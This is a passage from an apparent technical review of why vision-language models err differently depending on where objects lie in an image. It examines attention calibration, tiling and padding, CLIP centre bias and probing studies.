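### Even attention and even errors

None of these scores shows whether errors became more even across the image. Zhu, Tao and colleagues map attention by location, but they report errors only as averages. (Xing and colleagues did compare answers by location, using pasted objects, but the POPE gains they obtained by renumbering the tokens are averages too.)

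The averages still contain a clue. If uneven attention makes a model overlook objects in neglected places, correcting it should produce more hits. Converting the published accuracy and F1 scores for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO gives these rates, in per cent:

| Absent objects | Hits, before | Hits, with DAC | False alarms, before | False alarms, with DAC | d′, before | d′, with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
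| Random | 88.6 | 88.4 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Popular | 88.4 | 85.8 | 17.8 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Adversarial | 88.4 | 86.0 | 30.6 | 17.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Sensitivity improved, so DAC did more than make the model cautious. But hits stayed level or fell by more than two points, and the whole gain in accuracy came from questions about absent objects, which have no location. For mPLUG-Owl2 with popular sampling, the same conversion gives a fall in hits from 91 to 82 per cent. LLaVA-NeXT's results are harder to use because its hit rate before calibration comes out between 84 and 90 per cent depending on the sampling, although only the absent objects should differ between sampling methods.

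The scores are not evidence that calibration helps models find objects they would otherwise overlook because of their position. They also don't refute the idea that attention causes location gaps, since DAC could have reduced misses in neglected parts of the image and increased them in favoured ones, leaving the average about the same. Too much attention to a few uninformative tokens might also encourage a model to invent things.

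Training on yes/no questions probably explains part of DAC's gain as well. Zhu, Tao and colleagues report that DAC beat the unmodified model across the settings they tried, including one without the reward for consistent outputs across positions, though that setting did worst. Zhu, Bai and colleagues declined to compare their own method with DAC because its 5,400 training examples use the true object labels. They also object to using hallucination to study the effects of location, since a language model's general tendency to make things up can distort the results. That criticism is fair, but the measure they used instead can't detect false alarms.

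Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, question whether raw attention is the right measure. A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, and later layers mix the tokens further. They instead use relevancy maps, which trace each token's influence through all the layers. When InstructBLIP was given a black image, fewer than 10 per cent of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the total relevancy.

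That result shows a strong preference for certain tokens but not for certain places in the image. InstructBLIP, like BLIP-2, uses a resampler with 32 query tokens, so fewer than 10 per cent of them is at most three. The result doesn't connect those tokens to a corner or an edge.

Their method, CAAC, has two steps. The first flattens attention across the image tokens, but only partly, because Fazli and colleagues argue that complete uniformity would distort visual information. If V is the original attention and U the flattened version, the model uses

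$$(1-\beta)\,V + \beta\,U$$

with β between 0 and 1. The formula they print for U has a flaw. They say that it keeps the total attention on the image unchanged, but if two tokens have weights of 0.1 and 0.3, it gives each of them 0.03, and the total drops from 0.4 to 0.06. UAC's formula gives each token 0.2 and does preserve the total. The code may correct for this, but anyone who follows the printed formula will mostly weaken attention to the image instead of evening it out.

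In the second step, CAAC increases attention to all image tokens, wherever they lie, when the model's probability for its next word falls below a threshold. The lower the probability, the larger the increase. CAAC does this because invented objects in InstructBLIP's descriptions tended to come late in the text, where the model was less confident and the image had less influence. So these hallucinations depend on position in the answer rather than in the image. Fazli and colleagues report hallucination rates lower than the best competing method's by an average of 4 per cent on CHAIR and 1.8 per cent on AMBER, another test of descriptions. These figures are for both steps together, so they don't show the separate effect of flattening attention across the image.

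Newer work casts doubt on the link between the amount of attention and hallucination. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that real and invented objects receive equally strong visual attention in the middle and late layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The paper's supplement extends the analysis to LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Fazli and colleagues' finding that the image has less influence on invented objects may still hold, because they measured influence through the whole network, which can differ even when attention in particular layers is equal. But if Wang and colleagues are right, a map of how much attention each part of the image receives is a poor guide to where a model will invent objects.

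Other methods also treat unusual attention as a cause of hallucination but don't require attention to be uniform. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (2025) leaves the attention mechanism unchanged and offsets the influence of "blind tokens" when the model chooses its next word. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration* (2026) builds on the observation that a few attention heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) attend to irrelevant patches while most of the others stay reliable. It uses the median across heads as a standard and gently suppresses spatially inconsistent attention. Its advantage over calibration on a blank image is that a region most heads favour for a good reason can keep its attention.

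### Invented objects in free descriptions

Invented objects in captions are also hard to link to a position, because CHAIR doesn't assign them to a region. A caption that adds "a cup" to an empty table doesn't give the cup's coordinates. Researchers could count only the invented objects that a caption places ("a cup on the left") or ask about each region separately, but both approaches also depend on whether the model uses words such as "left" correctly.

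*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) offers another possible way to study this question. It traces invented objects to a small set of image tokens and finds that setting these to zero largely removes the problem. The set is only 1.5 per cent of all image tokens, which would be about nine of the 576 in LLaVA-1.5. Plotting those tokens on the grid for many images would show whether they cluster in particular places. A token's position would still be only a rough guide to where the misleading detail was, because the vision encoder has already mixed information from across the image.

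Any count of hallucinations by image region would also have to account for how much a model writes about each region. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the lengths of models' descriptions of paired images. With pictures of single objects, open models had a pronounced left-to-right bias. The average difference in length was 393.5 characters for InternVL3-8B, compared with 3.3 for GPT-5 Nano, a closed model. Instructions to answer in a structured format made balanced descriptions more common, especially in closed models, so part of the bias probably comes from how models compose an answer rather than what they perceive.

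The more objects a model mentions in a region, the more it will tend to invent there, even if its error rate is the same everywhere. Suppose a model mentions ten objects on the left of an image and five on the right, and invents one in ten on both sides. On average, it will invent twice as many objects on the left. A fair comparison would divide the number of invented objects in each region by the total number the model mentions there.

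## Can resizing, cropping and tiling cause location errors before the model runs?

Software prepares each image before the vision encoder receives it, and some of the steps can remove, shrink or split an object depending on where it is. This can cause serious errors with individual photographs, but it explains little of the gaps in the two large grid tests. Both tests used square images, which need no cropping, padding or squashing, so downscaling and tiling are the only preparation steps that could have contributed.

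Centre cropping and regular tiling also can't easily explain why Gemma3 was worse on the right than on the left, unless the order of the tiles matters. A centre crop removes the same amount from each side, and a regular grid has the same tile borders on both sides, so these steps could make a model worse at the edges or in the middle.

### Fitting a wide photograph into a square

Suppose the encoder accepts 336 × 336 pixels, as LLaVA-1.5's does, and the photograph has 1,920 × 1,080. There are three simple ways to make it fit:

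| Method | Part of the photograph that remains | New size of an object of 100 × 100 pixels | Token rows that the photograph fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre crop | Middle 56% of the width | 31 × 31 | 24 of 24 |
| Padding | All | 17.5 × 17.5 | 13.5 of 24 |
| Squashing | All | 17.5 × 31 | 24 of 24 |

Only the centre crop removes objects completely. It discards 420 pixels on each side, so the model cannot recover a dog that stood there.

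Padding keeps the whole photograph but moves it. The 73.5-pixel grey bar above the photograph pushes its top edge down by 5.25 token rows. The photograph then touches only rows 6 to 19, and 240 of the 576 image tokens contain only padding. Its top-left corner falls on token 121 instead of token 1. Moving an object from the top of the photograph to the bottom shifts its tokens by at most 312 places, compared with 552 in a square image, so any effect of token order should be weaker in wide photographs.

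Padding can also hide real content at the edges. In *LLaVA-UHD*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) surrounded coloured rectangles with the exact grey that LLaVA-1.5 uses as padding, then asked for the colour of the leftmost, rightmost, top or bottom area, which was grey. The model named the rectangle's colour instead in 87 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the side and the rectangle's shape. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model treats the grey area as padding, but they don't report a comparison with borders of another colour, so the model may just name the most conspicuous colour.

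They also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that needs no padding because it stretches the encoder's position embeddings to fit the image's shape. Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, but only by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Padding reduced accuracy more for very long images. When they doubled the longer side of each image with padding, the original model lost 5.4 points on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, and the version without padding lost 1.6. These are averages, so they don't show which parts of the images the errors came from.

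Squashing and downscaling treat every part of the image alike, so they shouldn't by themselves make errors more common in one location than another. They can still appear to do so in ordinary photographs, because distant objects are small and often lie near the horizon, so shrinking the image does the most damage there.

### How models cut an image into tiles

Tiling avoids most of the downscaling. The software enlarges or shrinks the image to fill a grid of tiles, and the encoder processes each tile separately. InternVL 1.5 uses tiles of 448 × 448 pixels (*How Far Are We to GPT-4V?*, 2024). Its software chooses the grid of up to 12 tiles whose proportions are closest to the image's. If several grids have the same proportions, it prefers one with an area of no more than twice the image's. It also adds a thumbnail of the whole image.

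The closest available proportions for the 1,920 × 1,080 photograph are 2:1, which either two or eight tiles can provide. Eight tiles cover 1.6 million pixels, well below twice the photograph's 2.1 million. If the software uses the eight-tile grid, it resizes the photograph to 1,792 × 896 pixels and divides it into four columns and two rows. Four tiles then meet at the exact centre of the photograph, where photographers often place their subject. This happens in any grid with an even number of rows and columns.

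A 100 × 100 pixel object would cross at least one tile border in about a quarter of its possible positions. The thumbnail shows the whole object, but at a width of only 23 pixels, compared with 93 in the tiles. Objects are therefore most at risk when they lie on a tile border and are too small to recognise in the thumbnail.

Other models place the borders elsewhere. *MM1.5* (2024) lists eight possible grids for a limit of four tiles, from a single tile to strips of four and a 2 × 2 square. LLaVA-UHD, the model that Xu and colleagues built, adjusts the shape of the tiles to the image. For an image of width W and height H and an encoder trained on images of width w and height h, it starts from

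$$N = \left\lceil \frac{WH}{wh} \right\rceil$$

tiles, and considers every grid of N − 1, N or N + 1 tiles. It chooses the m columns and n rows with the highest score

$$S = -\left|\log\frac{W n}{H m} - \log\frac{w}{h}\right|$$

which is zero when each tile has exactly the proportions that the encoder was trained on. An image of 672 × 1,008 pixels gives six square tiles in two columns and three rows. For other images, the tiles are slightly oblong, so the software has no need to pad them or distort their content.

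The Qwen models don't use tiles. According to Rizzoli and colleagues, Qwen2-VL's encoder handles images of different resolutions directly, but large images can still shrink. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-VL with a limit of about one million pixels, which would reduce the photograph to roughly 1,340 × 750. In 28 of the 32 layers of that model's encoder, patches exchange information only within small windows. The other four layers connect the whole image, so an object that crosses a window border doesn't stay split the way it would between tiles.

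### The order of tokens from different tiles

After the encoder processes the tiles, models order the resulting tokens in different ways. LLaVA-NeXT, in its usual configuration, joins the tokens from all the tiles into one large grid and lays it out row by row. InternVL and LLaVA-UHD keep each tile's tokens together and put one tile after another.

With four InternVL tiles in a 2 × 2 square, each tile supplies 16 rows of 16 tokens. When the tokens are ordered tile by tile, neighbouring tokens across the vertical border are 241 places apart in the sequence, compared with one place in a stitched grid. Neighbours across the horizontal border are 272 places apart, compared with 32.

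In a single grid, moving an object sideways barely shifts its tokens in the sequence, but in the tiled example it can shift them by up to 271 places. A large gap between left and right is therefore weaker evidence against token order as the cause when the model arranges its tokens tile by tile.

The language model also has to work out how the tiles fit together. LLaVA-UHD puts a comma between tiles in the same row and a line break between rows, and Xu and colleagues found lower accuracy on all six benchmarks without these separators. Cui and colleagues tested tile order by asking InternVL3-2B which of two objects was further left or right. Accuracy fell from 73.1 to 66.7 per cent when they split each image into two side-by-side tiles without a thumbnail, and to 63.0 per cent when they also swapped the tiles. These percentages are consistent with a set of 108 questions, so the swap itself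 would have led to only four fewer correct answers. The model's relative preference for the correct answer is better evidence. It fell by 0.64 on a logarithmic scale, with an interval of 0.40 to 0.90.

### GPT-4V's counting errors in 2024

The best-known errors that seem to come from tiling are those of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced. In March 2024, Xu and colleagues showed it synthetic images with four circles, triangles or squares and asked how many there were. They moved the shapes around the image, used three colours and asked each question 15 times.

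The average answer depended on where the shapes were, and the pattern followed squares of 256 × 256 pixels. Answers were closest to the truth for shapes in the corners, higher for those in the middle of each edge and highest for those in the central square. According to OpenAI's documentation, the model divided large images into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. Xu and colleagues suggest that the tiles overlapped whenever the image's size wasn't a multiple of 512. In an image 768 pixels wide, for example, two tiles would share the middle 256 pixels. A shape in the middle of an edge would therefore appear in two tiles, and one in the centre would appear in all four.

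The individual answers fit this explanation. GPT-4V gave the right answer, four, in 66.1 per cent of cases, and answered five in 16.6 per cent and three in 10.2 per cent. It also answered eight in 5.2 per cent and sixteen in 1.9 per cent, which are exactly two and four times the right number. These two answers made up only 7 per cent of the total but account for most of the average overcount of half an object.

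In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues gradually enlarged one image. Most answers were right while the image fitted into a single tile. Above that size, twelve became the most common answer, perhaps because the model counted incomplete circles in several tiles. At still larger sizes, the answers were a mix of nine, twelve and sixteen. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping tiles don't explain all the results, and outsiders could not inspect GPT-4V's preprocessing. But overlap is a more specific explanation than most in this field, because it predicts both where the errors occur and which wrong numbers the model gives.

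### Objects on tile borders

Tiles without overlap have the opposite problem, because they split any object that lies on a border. *FILA* (2024) calls this image fragmentation and argues that encoders have difficulty with important information at the borders.

*MOAT* (2025) tested the effect of tiling on newer closed models by having them count Mahjong pieces in pictures cropped to show only those pieces. It then turned tiling off by shrinking the pictures to fit into one tile, which was 384 × 384 pixels for Gemini and 512 × 512 for the GPT models. Accuracy rose from 52 to 70 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Pro, from 50 to 60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 39 to 47 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 45 to 48 per cent, and its average error grew slightly, from 0.91 to 1.01 pieces.

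These gains occurred even though the smaller pictures contained less detail. But shrinking a picture also changes the number of tokens and the size of each piece, so borders may not fully explain the gains. A more direct test would check whether the models miscounted mainly the pieces on a border.

*LVLM-COUNT* (2024) describes a way to divide an image without cutting through any objects. Software marks the objects, then searches for a path through the background, so the dividing line bends around them. The model counts the objects in each part, and the program adds the counts. Comparing straight and bent lines on the same image would show how much cutting through objects affects the count, with almost no change in resolution.

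A thumbnail of the whole image should limit the damage from tiling. In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025), a 3 × 3 split with a thumbnail scored 29.5 per cent on the benchmark MM-Vet, compared with 28.3 without tiling. The same split without the thumbnail did poorly on object hallucination. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, every tiled version did worse than the untiled model. Tile borders that cut through words could explain this, although the paper attributes it to its simple way of joining the tiles' tokens.

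### A second look at InternVL3's accuracy

Tile borders might explain an odd pattern in the nine-picture test by Zhu and colleagues. The revised version of their paper adds InternVL3-8B, with these accuracies in per cent:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 83.59 | 82.42 | 86.96 |
| Middle | 83.89 | 81.79 | 84.70 |
| Bottom | 86.41 | 82.37 | 83.67 |

Under InternVL 1.5's rule, the largest square grid of tiles allowed for the 840 × 840 pixel image is 2 × 2, because a 3 × 3 grid would have more than twice the image's area. The borders between these tiles miss the four corner pictures, cut each edge picture in half, and cut the central picture into quarters. Average accuracy falls in the same order, from 85.2 per cent in the corners to 83.3 per cent at the edges and 81.8 per cent in the centre.

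This calculation assumes that InternVL3 still uses the old rule and that Zhu and colleagues left tiling on, which they don't specify. The first assumption is plausible because *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) describes an extension of the same method in InternVL 2.5, and Cui and colleagues report that InternVL3 uses up to 12 tiles and a thumbnail by default.

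The same averages for other models weaken the case:

| Model | Tiles | Corners | Edges | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 2 × 2 by default | 85.2 | 83.3 | 81.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Probably 2 × 2 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 82.7 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | None | 82.1 | 81.9 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 70.2 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 72.8 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

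Three of the four Qwen models show the same order without using tiles, but their accuracy falls by only about one point or less from the corners to the centre, compared with 3.4 points for InternVL3. LLaVA-v1.6 is more accurate at the edges than in the corners, even though the tile borders probably run through the pictures at the edges.

InternVL3 averages 82.4 per cent on the two pictures divided only by the vertical border and 84.3 per cent on the two divided only by the horizontal border. If the harm came from separating a picture's two halves in the token sequence, the horizontal border should lower scores more, because another tile comes between them. A general weakness in the centre column would produce similar figures. The tile explanation is worth testing, but these results don't establish it.

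The test would be easy to run. Under the same rule, a square image larger than about 950 pixels is split into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles, whose borders line up with those between the nine pictures. Enlarging the image from 840 to 960 pixels would therefore keep every picture whole. If tile borders cause the pattern, it should disappear. Researchers could also limit InternVL3 to a single tile, as Cui and colleagues did in most of their experiments, but that would lower the resolution too. To give the tiled version the same level of detail, they could shrink the image to 448 pixels and enlarge it again before tiling.

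Rizzoli and colleagues' maps count against the tile explanation. Their single-object images measured 672 × 672 pixels, exactly the size of a 2 × 2 block of LLaVA-NeXT's tiles. If the model divided them that way, the tile borders ran through the middle row and middle column of the nine-by-nine grid. But LLaVA-NeXT 13B had the most trouble naming shapes in the top corners, far from any border, and it judged sheen best near the centre, where the borders meet.

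### Shifts smaller than a patch

Even without tiles, an object can lie inside one patch or across several. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this by sliding short numbers across the image in small steps. It used five open models from 2023 and 100 random numbers in each experiment. Most of the numbers had three digits and fitted inside a single patch.

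When the numbers moved sideways, four of the five models read them better when a patch border ran through them than when they lay within one patch. The exception was Fuyu-8B, whose patches are about twice as wide. Accuracy varied by about 10 points even for Qwen-VL-Chat, which was close to perfect overall. When the numbers moved up and down, only LLaVA-1.5 read them clearly better when a border ran through them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because a horizontal border cuts through every digit, while a vertical one cuts through at most one, and because the two halves of a number cut horizontally are further apart in the token sequence.

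A border between patches is therefore not necessarily harmful, perhaps because an object spread over more patches also gets more tokens. The encoder can still combine information from both sides of a patch border, which it can't do across a tile border.

In tests of location, moving an object by a few pixels can change the result. Each cell in Rizzoli and colleagues' grid is 74.7 pixels wide, or five and a third of LLaVA-NeXT's patches, so an object's alignment with the patches shifts by a third of a patch from one column to the next and repeats every three columns. The effect matters less for large shapes than for tiny digits. Researchers can remove it by testing each location several times with shifts of a few pixels and averaging the results.

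## Does the vision encoder already favour some parts of the image?

CLIP's vision encoder has no causal mask, but it still favours the centre when it summarises a whole image in one vector. Most multimodal models pass the vectors of the individual patches to the language model instead of this summary, and the evidence on whether those vectors are equally informative across the image is much weaker.

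### Centre bias in CLIP

In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 CLIP-family models with no language model attached. These models compare an image with several written answers and pick the closest match. They included OpenAI's original CLIP, the open version OpenCLIP, SigLIP, CoCa, EVA-02, ViTamin and three variants meant to capture finer detail.

The first test used 418 photographs from What'sUp, a dataset in which a small object is on, under, left of, or right of a table or chair. Chew and colleagues counted "on" as central (105 images) and the other three positions as off-centre (313 images). The possible answers to "What is in this image?" were the object alone, the furniture alone, both, or a distractor, and the correct answer was always both.

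Every model's accuracy fell when the object was off-centre, by between 17.5 and 56.0 percentage points. SigLIP fell from 97.1 to 69.6 per cent, and the largest EVA-02 model from 89.5 to 33.5. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and eight models scored below that on the off-centre images, so they must have tended to pick a particular wrong answer, probably the furniture alone. Chew and colleagues checked every image after preprocessing and found that all the objects were still visible, so cropping didn't cause the drop.

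But these photographs differ in more than the object's location. An object beside a chair may stand on the floor instead of on a seat, and its apparent size can change too. The second test, GRID, avoids this by pasting the same small picture onto a textured background of 224 × 224 pixels, once in the centre and once at a random place around the edge. The small pictures came from three standard collections of objects, clothes and food, with ten classes from each and 100 pictures per class.

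Chew and colleagues varied the pasted picture's width between one, three and five patches. They give exact figures for four models at the smallest size, on a seven-by-seven grid. These are the accuracies in both tests, in per cent:

| Model | What'sUp, centre | What'sUp, off-centre | GRID, centre | GRID, off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 19.1 | 15.7 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 30.5 | 26.0 |
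| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 17.2 | 15.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 35.2 | 31.4 |

With size and background held constant, the gaps shrink from 17.5–55.2 points to 2.1–4.5 points. They are probably still real, since each GRID accuracy is based on 3,000 pictures, so even the smallest gap is about twice its standard error. They also understate the effect of position, because the models could barely recognise such tiny pictures anywhere. If guessing gives 10 per cent, the models lost between 15 and 37 per cent of their advantage over guessing when the picture moved to the edge.

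But What'sUp and GRID rank the models in almost opposite orders. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 has the largest gap on What'sUp and the smallest on GRID, while the opposite is true of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Much of the What'sUp gap therefore probably comes from something other than location, such as the object's surroundings. Photographers' habit of centring the subject could explain the part that does come from location.

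### What the summary vector leaves out

Many CLIP models summarise an image with a class token, an extra token that gathers information from all the patches. Chew and colleagues propose that off-centre objects get lost at this step, which they call pooling. They examined the summary vector x with a method called SpLiCE, which rebuilds it from the vectors of concept words:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - x \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

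The columns of C are the word vectors and w holds their weights. The second term pushes most weights to zero, so only a few words remain. For a picture with a dog in the centre and a table, "dog" had the third-highest weight, 0.034. When the dog was at the edge, "dog" dropped out of the top eight words and the weight of "table" rose from 0.121 to 0.145.

In another picture, the class token attended mainly to a table, while the patch tokens also attended to a bottle and a socket. This suggests that the patch tokens keep information that the class token loses. But the evidence consists of selected examples, and SpLiCE can set a weak concept's weight to zero even if some trace of the concept remains.

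If the explanation is right, the encoder contributes little to the position effects in models such as LLaVA-1.5, which don't use the summary. Results for complete models also fit poorly with a centre bias inherited from the encoder. In the test with nine pictures, LLaVA-v1.6 was less accurate in the centre than elsewhere, and all seven models that Fan and colleagues mapped did better away from the centre.

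Chew and colleagues tried two remedies that need no training. The first uses a separate object detector to draw red boxes around the objects. On What'sUp, the boxes raised off-centre accuracy by 7.7 points on average but lowered centre accuracy from 70.1 to 63.2 per cent. Nearly half of the reduction in the gap between the two came from this drop in the centre. On GRID, the boxes lowered accuracy in both places and widened the average gap from 3.5 to 4.8 points.

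The second remedy stops the class token from attending to itself in the last layer. If A₀ⱼ is its attention to patch j, the new attention is

$$\tilde{A}_{0j} = \frac{A_{0j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} A_{0k}}$$

where N is the number of patches. In the four models that they tested, this raised average off-centre accuracy on What'sUp from 41.3 to 50.2 per cent, and accuracy in the centre from 77.6 to 82.2.

The method improves the summary, but it does little to test the explanation for centre bias. The formula multiplies the attention to every patch by the same factor, so a central patch with three times the weight of an edge patch still has three times as much afterwards. On GRID, where only location differs, accuracy rose by about half a point in both places and the gap stayed at 3.4 points. A better test would shift attention from the centre to the edges and check whether the gap closes.

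### Do patch vectors change with location?

The encoder's patch vectors can depend on where a patch is in the image. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes (simple classifiers or regressions on a network's internal vectors) to predict a patch's coordinates from the encoder's output. They used 100 microscope images of materials with no preferred direction, so the content gave little clue to a patch's position.

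For DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, the probes explained at least 80 per cent of the variation in position. Some numbers in each vector rose steadily across the image, whatever the image showed. The effect was much weaker in CLIP and other encoders trained on captions or labels. An encoder can therefore give the same texture different vectors in different places even without a causal mask, but this is less of a concern for models built on CLIP.

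Zhu and colleagues tested more directly whether location changes what the vectors say about an image's content. They pasted each of 1,000 captioned images onto a white background in nine positions and measured the similarity

$$\cos\big(g(f_v(I)),\, E(C)\big)$$

where f is the vision encoder, g the projector, I the image and E(C) the language model's embeddings of the caption. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In all five models it stayed nearly the same across the nine positions, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the encoder doesn't cause the location gap.

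This test is much easier than the accuracy test that revealed the gap, because it shows a single image on a white background rather than among eight other photographs. An encoder could represent a dog equally well in all nine positions when the rest of the image is blank, but poorly in some of them when other photographs fill the rest.

An average can also hide lost detail. Suppose the similarity is normally 0.30 but falls to 0.20 for one image in 20 when that image is in a corner. The average for that corner would fall only to 0.295. If the model failed on every affected image, its accuracy there would drop by up to five points, which is more than the gap between Qwen2.5-VL-7B's best and worst positions in the nine-picture test.

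The similarity measure is also uncertain. An image has hundreds of tokens and a caption has several, and the formula doesn't specify how to reduce them to two vectors. If Zhu and colleagues averaged the image tokens, the result would stay stable wherever the image was, because about eight-ninths of the tokens represented white background. They don't describe a comparison with wrong captions, which would show whether the similarity depends on the image's content. Fan and colleagues found a wide separation between projected image features and word embeddings, which is another reason to doubt that the cosine similarity between them measures understanding well.

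One of the paper's observations suggests that the encoder or projector contributes to the location gaps. Models with higher similarity, such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, had smaller location gaps than LLaVA-v1.6, which had low similarity. Five models are too few to establish a connection, and cosine similarities from different models aren't strictly comparable. But if the connection is real, better visual features would make accuracy vary less with location, even though location doesn't affect the average similarity.

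### The masking test

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models find the relevant picture wherever it is. They chose 20 pictures for each of the nine positions, 180 samples in total, and divided each grid image into 400 small regions. They turned the regions white one at a time and recorded how much this changed the model's score for the word it had given as its answer. A large change means the region mattered to the answer.

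The regions that mattered most lay within the matching picture wherever it was placed. This is good evidence that the models don't simply ignore part of the image, but not that they recognise the picture equally well everywhere, because a model can use the right region and still answer wrongly.

The sample is also too small to detect most of the gaps at issue. With 20 pictures per position, InternVL3's 5.2-point gap is about one picture.

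The larger problem is that the test runs through the whole model. Zhu and colleagues treat its result as a reason to rule out perception and look for the cause in the language model, but the scores they measured come from the language model. If uniform importance maps proved that a component had no location gap, they would rule out the language model as well as the encoder.

### Between the encoder and the language model

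Fan and colleagues examined the parts of the model separately. They trained linear probes to name an object or an arrow's direction, first from the encoder's features and then from the same features after the projector. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Objects, before projector | Objects, after | Arrows, before projector | Arrows, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.2 | 3.2 | 82.6 | 11.7 |
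| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.6 | 14.1 | 91.2 | 20.7 |
| Vila | 21.9 | 9.7 | 96.5 | 13.2 |
| InternVL | 22.1 | 13.2 | 96.4 | 33.9 |
| Ovis | 21.9 | 13.3 | 96.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.6 | 65.9 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA3.2-11B-V | 22.2 | 11.9 | 100 | 98.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that most projectors destroy information beyond recovery. They attribute this to poor alignment between the encoder and the language model, and to errors that build up from one part of the model to the next. They suggest that Qwen2-VL avoids the loss because its developers trained the encoder and language model together.

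The drops are striking, but "beyond recovery" is too strong, because a language model can extract information in more complicated forms than a linear probe can. After LLaVA-1.5's projector, the probe identified arrows no better than chance, but the complete model beat chance both in the middle of the image and around it, so some of the information probably survived.

For Qwen2-VL, the larger loss appears to come after the projector. The probe identified 65.9 per cent of objects from the projector's output, but the complete model named only about 6 to 7 per cent. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the researchers trained the probe for this task and the model had to answer in words. Even so, the projector is unlikely to be the main bottleneck.

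To test the language model alone, without an encoder or projector, Fan and colleagues replaced the image with a grid of words. The six language models named the object in 85 to 100 per cent of cases with one kind of background and 42 to 98 per cent with another, but gave the right coordinates in at most 5.5 per cent. They also report that the models' answers depended on position in the grid.

These results don't show where the performance gap between image locations comes from. The probe accuracies are averaged over all locations, and the examples in which the encoder's errors match the complete model's vary the object's size and background, not its location. A simple next step would be to break down the probe results by location. If probes applied before the projector were weak in the same locations as the complete model, the cause would lie in the encoder or in preprocessing. If only probes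 applied after the projector were weak there, the projector would be the more likely cause.

### How models represent location

Researchers also disagree about which part of a model records where objects are. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that it is mainly the encoder. They used pictures of three objects in a row or column and trained probes on the image tokens to tell which object came first, second or third. The probes were almost perfect on new pictures, and they also gave consistent answers for background tokens, in strips that lined up with each object.

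The next experiment replaced the tokens of the left and right strips with those from another picture, chosen so that the colours stayed the same and only the order changed. Qwen2-VL-7B then named the square on the wrong side. Replacing only the squares' own tokens didn't reliably have this effect. When Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed the encoder's information about order, the model's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to between 43 and 62, compared with 33 for guessing. The language model could partly rebuild the order in its middle layers, and in one of the five models, Pixtral-12B, it seemed to do nearly all of the work of determining the order.

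The researchers then strengthened the encoder's order signal in photographs from COCO. This corrected 54.5 per cent of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors about left and right or above and below, compared with 13.1 per cent when they added random signals. But these figures use whichever strength worked best for each photograph. With a strength chosen in advance, the method corrected 10 of 31 new errors about left and right and 8 of 21 about above and below, while random signals corrected 5 and 4 respectively.

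Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, reach the opposite conclusion for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5. They trained probes at every layer to predict each token's row and column. Position was easy to decode from the encoder's early layers but was mostly lost by its last layers, except at the corners of the image. It could be decoded again in the language model, most clearly at layer 12 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 7 of InternVL3.5-8B. They infer that the language model uses the corners and the order of the tokens to determine where each row ends.

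The two findings may be compatible, because they come from different models and the probes had tasks of different difficulty. A probe that could detect only whether a token came from the left, middle or right third of the image would score 100 per cent on that three-way task, but would identify the correct one of LLaVA-1.5's 24 columns only 12.5 per cent of the time.

Settling this dispute wouldn't explain the location gap, because representing location is different from being equally accurate everywhere. An encoder could record every patch's exact coordinates and still lose detail in the corners, or it could discard all location information and recognise a dog equally well anywhere in the image.

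LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5 need the order of the image tokens to locate objects, but hardly need it to identify them. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score for drawing boxes around objects fell from 35.3 to 1.9 per cent, while its accuracy in listing the objects rose from 58.1 to 62.4 per cent. InternVL3.5 lost 67.9 points on drawing boxes and only 2.1 on listing objects.

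## How much comes from the way training images are framed and described?

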